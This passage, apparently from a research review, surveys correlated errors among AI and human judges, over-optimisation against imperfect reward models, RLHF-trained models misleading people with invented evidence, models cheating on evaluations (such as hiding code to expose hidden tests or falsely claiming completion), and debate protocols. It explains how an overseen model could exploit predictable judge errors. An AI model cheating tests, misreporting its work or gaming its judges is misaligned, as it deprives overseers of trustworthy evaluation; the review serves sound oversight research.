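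Shared failures also make unanimity misleading. A unanimous panel of three judges is wrong 1.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but 13.8% of the time if they share the misconception. That is slightly worse than the 11.1% error rate when such judges split two to one, because a split rules out the items on which they all fail together.

Voting can even increase the error rate. Suppose a judge errs 60% of the time on a difficult 30% of items and 3% of the time on the rest, for an overall error rate of about 20%. If it votes on each item enough times, the majority will be wrong on nearly all the difficult items, and the overall error rate will rise to about 30%.

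### Comparing different judges

φ can also compare two different judges. (If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, e₁e₂ replaces e², and the denominator becomes the square root of e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂).) The judges with the shared misconception have a φ of 0.44, which is realistic for AI models.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member alone on 71.8%.

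A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

Kohli's nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. As n grows, this effective number approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so a thousand judges with this correlation would carry less information than three independent ones. The effective number describes how noisy the panel's average vote is, and it doesn't directly predict how often the majority will be right.

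Changing the prompt or the temperature didn't help much. The effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the labels or raised the temperature, and it fell to 1.94 when the models reasoned step by step. Hard items don't seem to explain the correlation either. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94% of items, but the panel was right on only 72%. Allowing for how much people disagreed about each item explained only 6.8% of that gap.

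More accurate judges may share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten judges, built from five small open models, judge pairs of answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of a subset of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, although they come from three different companies.

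Errors in the answer key could cause part of that correlation. If a reference answer is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly will appear to have made the same mistake. Suppose several judges each err on 4% of items, independently, and another 4% of the key's labels are wrong at random. Each judge will appear to err on about 7.7% of items, and the apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by reversing up to 10% of the labels at random, which hardly changed the correlation. But they report this check for the small models, which make so many real errors that a few bad labels make little difference. Before concluding that strong judges make the same mistakes, researchers should recheck the reference answers for the items that all of them appear to get wrong.

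A low average correlation can be misleading too. Hossain and colleagues simulated a failure shared by only some of the ten judges. They reversed the labels on items where the judges most sensitive to answer order strongly supported the same answer. The panel's majority became less reliable, but the average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Researchers therefore need to check for groups of judges that fail together, in addition to measuring the average correlation.

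Counting correlated votes as separate evidence also makes a result look more certain than it is. In repeated tests with ten judges and 100 items, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference 79% of the time when they counted all 1,000 votes separately, but only 52% when they counted each item once.

Models make correlated errors in quite different kinds of work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation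 is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction, but this also affects human forecasters.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models can both be wrong without giving the same wrong answer, and φ ignores this difference. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure of similarity that takes it into account, called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

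CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the chance, averaged over all questions, that two models would pick the same option if each chose according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. For example, two unrelated models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions will both be right on 49% of them and pick the same wrong option on 3% (0.3 × 0.3 / 3), for a total of 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, their CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A CAPA of 0 means two models agree no more often than their accuracies imply.

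Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of this correlation reflects accuracy, since capable judges tend to resemble other capable models. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, but it was still significant for every judge.

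In one example, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as a judge, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. A judge therefore seems inclined to accept mistakes that it would make itself, and using a judge from another company may not prevent this if the two models make similar mistakes.

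The problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models on a public leaderboard, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors. Two of the models it tested, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although there is no publicly stated connection between them.

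Similarity also matters in weak-to-strong training. In experiments with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, Goel and colleagues found that the student improved more when it was less similar to its teacher. They also looked at questions that the teacher got wrong but the student model got right when trained on correct labels. When trained on the teacher's labels instead, the student still got 71.9% of these right, so the teacher's errors made it miss at most about 28%.

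In these results, similarity correlates with lenient judging and smaller training gains, but it may not cause them. To show causation, researchers would need to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable. The similarity scores also come from multiple-choice questions, and mistakes in essays or research might overlap less.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) samples five answers to each question from each of two models and pairs every answer from one with every answer from the other, giving 25 pairs per question. Among pairs with at least one wrong answer, it calculates the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. It then uses other models to estimate how often wrong answers to that question would match anyway. This helps to distinguish a question with one tempting wrong option from a misconception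 particular to the two models.

### Human errors with and without AI help

People and AI models might err on different items. Shi and colleagues tested this with 3,957 items from eight datasets relevant to AI safety. The tasks included judging whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive and whether a household robot should refuse a task. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. At least three people judged each item without help, and at least three judged it with each of two kinds of AI help. The most common answer in each group counted as that group's verdict.

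People without help were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%, but they often erred on different items.

| Outcome | People and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | People and Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Only the people were right | 12.7% | 13.2% |
| Only the model was right | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| Both were wrong | 22.0% | 23.4% |

Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or Sonnet would have been right on 78.0% of the items. Both were wrong on the other 22.0%, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent. On the 3,163 items held back for testing, errors were more correlated between Sonnet and Gemini (0.60) than between people and a model (0.41). People also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, despite being less accurate than Gemini overall.

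The two kinds of help reduced this advantage. In one, called Top-N, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. In the other, iterative subtask delegation, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about.

| Help for the people | Model compared | People right overall | People right when the model was wrong | Error correlation with the model* |
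|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 0.39 |
| Top-N from Sonnet | Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 0.62 |
| None | Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 0.41 |
| Subtasks from Gemini | Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 0.68 |

*Calculated from the published accuracies on all 3,957 items.

The help barely changed people's overall accuracy, so measuring only that would have missed its effect on which items they got wrong. People became much worse at catching the model's mistakes, while their accuracy on items that the model got right rose by 7.3 points with Top-N and 11.5 with subtasks. With help, their errors were about as similar to the model's as another AI model's would be.

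Some of the lost corrections were false acceptances. People approved 10.3% of detailed plans for unsafe household tasks without help, 18.8% with Top-N, and 15.1% with subtasks.

Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time on the deception dataset, and 16% on a dataset about which of two replies a user had preferred. They didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so its reasons may have persuaded them. Confirmation bias could also have contributed.

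Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability. But a less able group should have done worse on all items, whereas the assisted groups did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right. Both comparisons use the same unassisted group, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

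Each kind of help came from a different model, so differences in the results could be due to the model rather than the method. The advice people saw could also differ from the model answers used for comparison. On two of the datasets, the compared models could search the web but the assistants could not, which may help explain why Top-N lowered human accuracy by 26.3 points on one of them. The researchers chose datasets on which AI models made many mistakes, so people may have less to contribute on ordinary tasks than the 12.7% suggests.

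The format of the answers also affected the results. On the cultural knowledge dataset, the analysis program initially discarded 25.8% of unassisted answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but it discarded almost none of the answers from people who had help with subtasks. Until the researchers corrected this error, it accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtask help on that dataset.

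### Predicting where a judge will err

An overseen model can learn little from an error that recurs on only one unusual item. It can exploit an error only if some feature predicts that error in answers the judge has not yet seen.

| Source of the error | The same judge, asked again | Other judges | A predictor tested on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lapse of attention | Usually right | Usually right | No better than chance |
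| One oddly worded answer | Wrong again | Often wrong too | No better than chance |
| One judge's habit, such as favouring long answers | Wrong again | Usually right | Better than chance |
| A misconception that all the judges share | Wrong again | Wrong too | Better than chance |

To tell systematic errors from random ones, researchers can collect wrong answers, record which ones the judge approves, and train a model to predict approval from the content of the answers. They then test the model on new wrong answers. If it does better than chance, the false acceptances have a pattern, and a training process that rewards approval could learn the same pattern, usually from far more data than the researchers had.

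A predictor should be trained only on the judge's verdicts on wrong answers. If it is trained on all the verdicts, it may just learn which questions are difficult, and not what kind of wrong answer would pass.

Shi and colleagues trained predictors of the broader kind. One used Qwen3.5-9B's questions, reasoning and answers to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.728. A similar predictor of whether a person would be right reached 0.606. People's errors therefore seem harder to predict, which is mildly reassuring, but these figures are only a minimum for how predictable the errors are. They trained the first predictor on just 348 answered questions, and a better one might find patterns it missed.

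Some patterns are visible without any training. Each question about cultural knowledge required true-or-false verdicts on several statements, of which usually only one was true. When Sonnet marked more than one as true and people disagreed with it, the people were right in 96 cases and Sonnet in 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one as true, it was right in 133 disagreements and the people in 20. Among clearly specified household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. The household pattern is more worrying because the errors are false acceptances on a recognisable kind of task.

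An overseen model that resembles its judge may not need to learn a separate predictor of the judge's verdicts. If the two share a misconception, the model will unintentionally produce wrong answers that the judge approves. A model that is trying to get wrong answers approved could use its own assessment of an answer to estimate the judge's verdict.

Failing to find a pattern doesn't prove that there is none. Suppose a judge approves about 5% of wrong answers, nearly all at random, but always approves one recognisable type that makes up one wrong answer in 1,000. Only about 2% of its false acceptances follow the pattern, so even a predictor that had learned the pattern perfectly would have an AUROC of just 0.51, which most researchers would take for chance. The pattern would be easier to see among the wrong answers that the predictor scores as most likely to pass, because the judge would approve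 all of those instead of about 5%.

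## What happens when a model is optimised against an imperfect judge

Optimisation keeps the answers that the judge approves, including wrong ones it fails to catch, and drops the rest. These wrong answers can come to outnumber the correct ones even if the judge gets no worse. This can happen without any training, and the judge's errors don't need to follow a pattern, as the second judge's did in the earlier 5% example.

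### Trying again until the judge approves

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, entirely at random, and a model keeps producing new answers to a question until the judge accepts one. If a share p of the model's attempts are correct, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

0.05(1 − p) / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p))

| Attempts that are correct | Average number of attempts until one is accepted | Accepted answers that are wrong |
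|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5% |
| 5% | 11 | 50% |
| 1% | 17 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 98% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. On the harder questions, it receives so many wrong answers that the small fraction it accepts by mistake outnumbers the correct answers.

More attempts can't solve this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with a correct answer after at most N attempts as

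(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where s is the chance that the judge accepts an attempt and a is the chance that the attempt is both accepted and correct. As N grows, the result approaches a/s, which is 16% in the third row of the table. The only ways past that ceiling are a better model or a better judge.

The error also grows with the number of attempts when a workload mixes easy and hard questions, as real workloads do. For example, a model might get 90% of its attempts right on half the questions and 1% right on the other half.

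| Attempts allowed per question | Questions with a correct accepted answer | Questions with a wrong accepted answer | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 3% | 6% |
| 2 | 50% | 5% | 9% |
| 10 | 53% | 19% | 27% |
| No limit | 58% | 42% | 42% |

The model settles nearly all the easy questions within two attempts. After that, almost every newly accepted answer is to a hard question, and 84% of those answers are wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit here is two attempts, even if computing is free.

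*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on the programming problems in HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests served as the judge, and a much longer test suite determined whether a program was correct. For four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer if the harm from a faulty program was four times the benefit of a correct one. When the relative harm was greater, the best number could be zero. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however many attempts they were given, because too many of their accepted programs were faulty.

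The share of faulty programs rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also used human-written tests for short programs, so the best limits on attempts could be quite different for other tests or programs.

Iyengar reused their data and found what seems to be the opposite. The original HumanEval tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs, but those are harder to catch. A developer who had measured the tests' false acceptance rate on Vicuna-7B would underestimate the rate for GPT-4o by a factor of about 20.

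Scores are easier to adjust than pass-or-fail tests. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from the 8B version. When Iyengar set a separate pass mark for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine of the 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from the 70B version.

Consulting more judges works on some tasks and fails on others. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine verdicts cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Extra verdicts lower the ceiling if they increase acceptance of wrong answers by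 a larger factor than acceptance of correct ones.

### Choosing the highest score

A developer can generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n, instead of stopping at the first acceptable answer. The judge's average accuracy then matters less than its accuracy on the answers it scores highest. Iyengar tried this with a score that combines many judges and reward models. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% from accepting and rejecting answers. On GPQA, it was right only about 43% of the time, which was worse than using a single verdict.

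*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of what happens as a model is optimised harder against an imperfect judge. Because enough human ratings would have cost too much, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimised against each proxy by best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

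They measured the pressure by KL divergence, which is zero when the optimised model produces the same distribution of answers as the original and grows as the two distributions move apart. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

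α describes how much true quality the optimisation gains at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat into that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n reaches its highest true gain, 1.0, at about n = 150. By n = 60,000 the gain is down to 0.66. Anyone watching only the proxy score would see no reason to stop.

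Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, without deriving them from theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues also found that optimising a larger language model (6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion) brought less improvement, but true quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning, which many developers do to limit this problem, had about the same effect on true quality as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

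Some newer methods train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too. The paper used GPT-4's preferences to measure true quality, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes later theoretical work on a further limit of best-of-n, where the average reward may stop improving as n increases if the original model doesn't cover enough of the good answers.

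More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a formula in which the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, as they did, raises √(log M) by about 1.0. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would add only about 0.8.

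The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peaks when the preference labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, a plain log M fit almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the square root. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted KL divergence should grow with log M, since any faster growth risks over-optimisation. They have not yet tested this with human preferences or by training the language model.

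### Why true quality can fall

The simplest model of a noisy score predicts that optimisation becomes less efficient but never harmful. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both have a normal distribution. An increase in proxy score then brings an increase in true quality equal to

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

of its size. If the two variances are equal, half of every improvement is real. True quality always rises under this model, so the decline that Gao and colleagues observed must have come from errors of another kind. The errors could depend on the content of the answer, or extreme errors could be more common than a normal distribution allows.

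*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a model can earn a very high average score by occasionally giving an answer that the judge vastly overrates. This can happen when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

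Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds x is 1/x², which is heavy-tailed. One answer in a million then has an error above 1,000. Errors above 1,000 average 2,000, so if training makes such answers appear once in 200 times, the average score rises by about 10, while the KL divergence is only about 0.04. If the model instead gave answers with an error above 1,000,000 once in 200,000 times, the average score would rise by the same amount, but the KL divergence would be below 0.0001. Even a strict limit on KL divergence would therefore allow this gain, although almost all the model's answers would be no better than before. If the chance of an error above x were e^(−x), which is light-tailed, the same gain from errors of either size would require a KL divergence of about 10.

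Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. But they doubt that errors are independent in practice.

The heavy-tailed result proves that such bad models exist and score well, but training might not find them. The scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, although this evidence is weak because the most realistic test used 16,000 sampled texts, too few to reveal much about one-in-a-million events. A judge that can only pass or fail an answer has no extreme scores, so this mechanism can't affect it. Such a judge can still have a systematic error that training exploits, and researchers have shown that some inputs reliably fool judges.

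### How much random noise training tolerates

Random errors do much less harm in training than in resampling. With resampling, a single false acceptance can give the user a wrong answer. Training averages over many thousands of verdicts, and random false acceptances are spread over many different wrong answers, so training doesn't reinforce any particular mistake much. The same judge that leaves 84% of accepted answers wrong on a very hard question could still be useful for training a model to answer it. That advantage disappears if the developer trains the model to imitate the accepted answers, because most of them would be wrong.

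In the idealised model of Rad and colleagues, training improves a model as long as the judge is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. Experiments with real models broadly support this, but their results differ on how much the judge's errors reduce the improvement.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced some answers in the key with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers in the key wrong, most models did about as well as with a correct key. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when 70% were wrong, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse at 50%.

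A rough calculation suggests why the limit can lie above 50%. If 70% of the key is wrong, a correct answer earns credit on 30% of questions. If the most common wrong answer makes up 40% of a model's wrong answers, a wrong answer earns credit 28% of the time (0.7 × 0.4), so correct answers keep a slight advantage. If it makes up 60%, wrong answers earn credit 42% of the time and training favours them. The paper itself links the differences to how quickly training reward levels off, since combinations of model and task where it levels off sooner generally tolerate less noise.

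*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of label noise. Accuracy was measurably lower with 20% to 30% of the labels wrong. At 50%, several training algorithms designed to handle noise still scored 3.1% to 7.3% below ordinary training on clean labels. Noise also shortened the models' reasoning. On the hardest test, its average length fell from 1,343 tokens with clean labels to 932 when every label was wrong.

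These results conflict less than they seem to, because a loss of a few points at 30% noise can be "close to" clean training by one standard and a measurable penalty by another. For someone deciding whether a judge is good enough to train against, it usually matters more whether the model improves a little less or gets worse.

Preference data also tolerates noise. When Aouad and colleagues added noise to the preferences, 33.6% of the labels changed, yet the peak in true quality still grew with √(log M). The noise was milder than that percentage suggests, because labels were most likely to change when the two answers had similar scores, so many of the changes affected pairs where the choice hardly mattered.

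A developer who knows the rates of random error can also adjust the reward to correct for them, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* proposes.

This tolerance ends when errors depend on the content of the answer, even if they are rare. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* also tested training without an answer key, in one version by rewarding the model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Reward rose sharply, and then performance dropped. Both this reward and the randomly corrupted key could credit the model's most common wrong answer, but the corrupted key does so on an arbitrary set of questions, whereas a majority vote does so on exactly the questions where the model is usually wrong. A model can also raise its majority-vote reward by giving the same answer every time, whether or not it is correct.

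### Training against human judgement

Most of these experiments used a program or a model as the judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training also makes a model better at getting wrong answers past people. (They are a different team from the Wen and colleagues who studied critiques of critiques. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

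They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer two-option questions about long stories and to argue for its answer. One run used a reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other used one based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They also trained a coding model of the same size on programming problems, rewarding it for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

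People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 judges of story questions had three minutes per question, and the ten students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and source of the training reward | Change in human approval | Human verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
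| Stories, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy hardly changed. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed.

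If true accuracy stayed exactly the same, the first two columns of figures imply that false acceptances rose by about 11, 8 and 14 percentage points of all outputs in the three rows. This increase accounts for all of the extra error in the second and third rows and about two thirds of it in the first.

After training, the models argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with invented or cherry-picked evidence that people found more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the human judges wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test suite. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but it usually failed the first test a person tried.

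Wen and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Between 71% and 90% of the judges got worse, depending on the task, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. Judges of programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds compared with 540), so rushing doesn't explain their errors either. The most informative check was training models on the true reward. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, which points to the flawed reward as the cause.

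The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for careful oversight. People had only three minutes to check an answer about a long story, and they had no AI help. The programming reward was also an especially weak judge, although its correlation with people's verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between people (0.63). On the other hand, the two models had only 7 billion parameters each, and a more capable model might find better ways to win approval. The evidence still seems to come from this one team and these two models, so we can be more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size. An independent replication with current models and assisted judges would be very valuable.

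### When a model cheats on its own evaluation

Any approval of a solution to an impossible task is a false acceptance. Bowkis and colleagues cite 2026 figures for such tasks, showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29% of samples. Such behaviour makes it hard even to measure what a model can do.

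In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its attempt to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

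| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. Counting cheating as success accepts the automatic scorer's verdict. Counting it as failure is much more sensible, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the result as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. This estimate could be too low, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly, or too high if some cheating escaped detection. Leaving the cases out removes all the data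 for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

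The evaluation doesn't show that training against flawed tests caused the cheating, and METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often it occurs. METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught and reported such incidents. A sharp drop in detected cheating in a later model would be harder to interpret, because the model might cheat less or might have learned to avoid detection.

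### How to test a judge under pressure

A developer can find out how quickly a judge fails by increasing the optimisation pressure in steps and measuring both the judge's scores and the true quality of the outputs at each step. This requires tasks with trustworthy reference answers that neither the judge nor the training process can use.

Best-of-n is the cheapest place to start because it needs no training. Values of 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 for n correspond to KL divergences of about 0, 0.6, 1.8, 3.2, 4.5 and 5.9. One large pool of answers per question is enough for all of them. If N answers are ranked from the lowest judged score to the highest, the chance that the answer in position i wins a random selection of n is

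C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the true quality of the answers with these weights gives the expected true quality for that n. At high values of n, nearly all the weight falls on the top few answers, so expert graders should spend most of their time there. For a judge that only passes or fails answers, the developer can vary the number of attempts allowed instead.

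The next step is to train a model against the judge and save copies along the way. At each stage, the developer should report:

- the average judged quality and the average true quality, with the gap between them
- the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts
- the share of accepted answers that are wrong

The last two can move in opposite directions, as they did for weak and strong models on HumanEval. Grading about 400 answers per stage gives a margin of error of roughly five percentage points for true accuracy. That is small enough to clearly detect a result like the one in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, where judged quality rose by 14 points and true quality didn't move.

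If people are the judges, they should see outputs from all stages in random order, with the same time limit and no indication of where each output came from. A reward model trained on their earlier verdicts can't replace them, because it won't show whether the trained model also misleads people. Where possible, a second run trained on the true reward helps distinguish problems caused by the judge from problems caused by the training setup. If the overseen model cheats, the developer should report three sets of results, as METR did, one with cheating counted as failure, one with it counted as success and one with it left out.

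KL divergence is useful for comparing stages of the same method, but not for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same amount of optimisation, so a safe KL limit for one method doesn't apply to the other.

For tasks without reference answers, the developer can only run the test on similar tasks that have them, and stop optimising well before the point where true quality peaked on those tasks. A flat gap in the best-of-n test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because reinforcement learning samples far more than 1,024 attempts and can find rare types of wrong answer that the test missed.

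## Debate protocols designed to tolerate wrong judgements

Testing a judge under optimisation pressure can reveal how quickly it fails, but doesn't prevent the failure. Some theorists have tried to design debate rules so that a limited number of wrong judgements can't change the outcome, and to prove that the rules work.

Debate protocols designed to tolerate wrong judgements start from recursive debate, which suits arguments that are too long for a person to read. One model, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. Another model, the critic, picks a subclaim it considers false, and the prover splits that one further. They continue until a subclaim is simple enough for a person to judge directly, and that judgement decides the debate.

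*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. A critic claims that a function in a large code change returns the wrong value for a certain input. The prover traces through the function, the critic disputes one call to a library, and the prover cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system uses a different version of the library. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

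### One answer decides the debate

If each claim splits into ten subclaims and the debate lasts four rounds, the full tree has 10,000 final questions, but the human judge answers only one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any calculation a circuit of a million logic gates can perform, there is a debate in which the judge inspects at most 23 bits of what the debaters wrote.

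When people judge only a small part of an argument, the verdict depends more on each of their answers. Suppose the prover's claim is true and depends on all 10,000 statements that the debate could end on, but people would wrongly reject 1% of them. If the critic chose its path at random, people would give the wrong verdict in 1% of debates. A critic that can predict people's mistakes will steer the debate to one of those 100 statements and win every time. Even if people wrongly rejected only one true statement in 10,000, about 63% of debates this size would contain at least one such statement. A dishonest prover can exploit the opposite mistake by building its argument so that the false step is one people accept.

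### Obfuscated arguments

Recursive debate can also fail when human judgement is perfect. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that in debates with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for these "obfuscated arguments".

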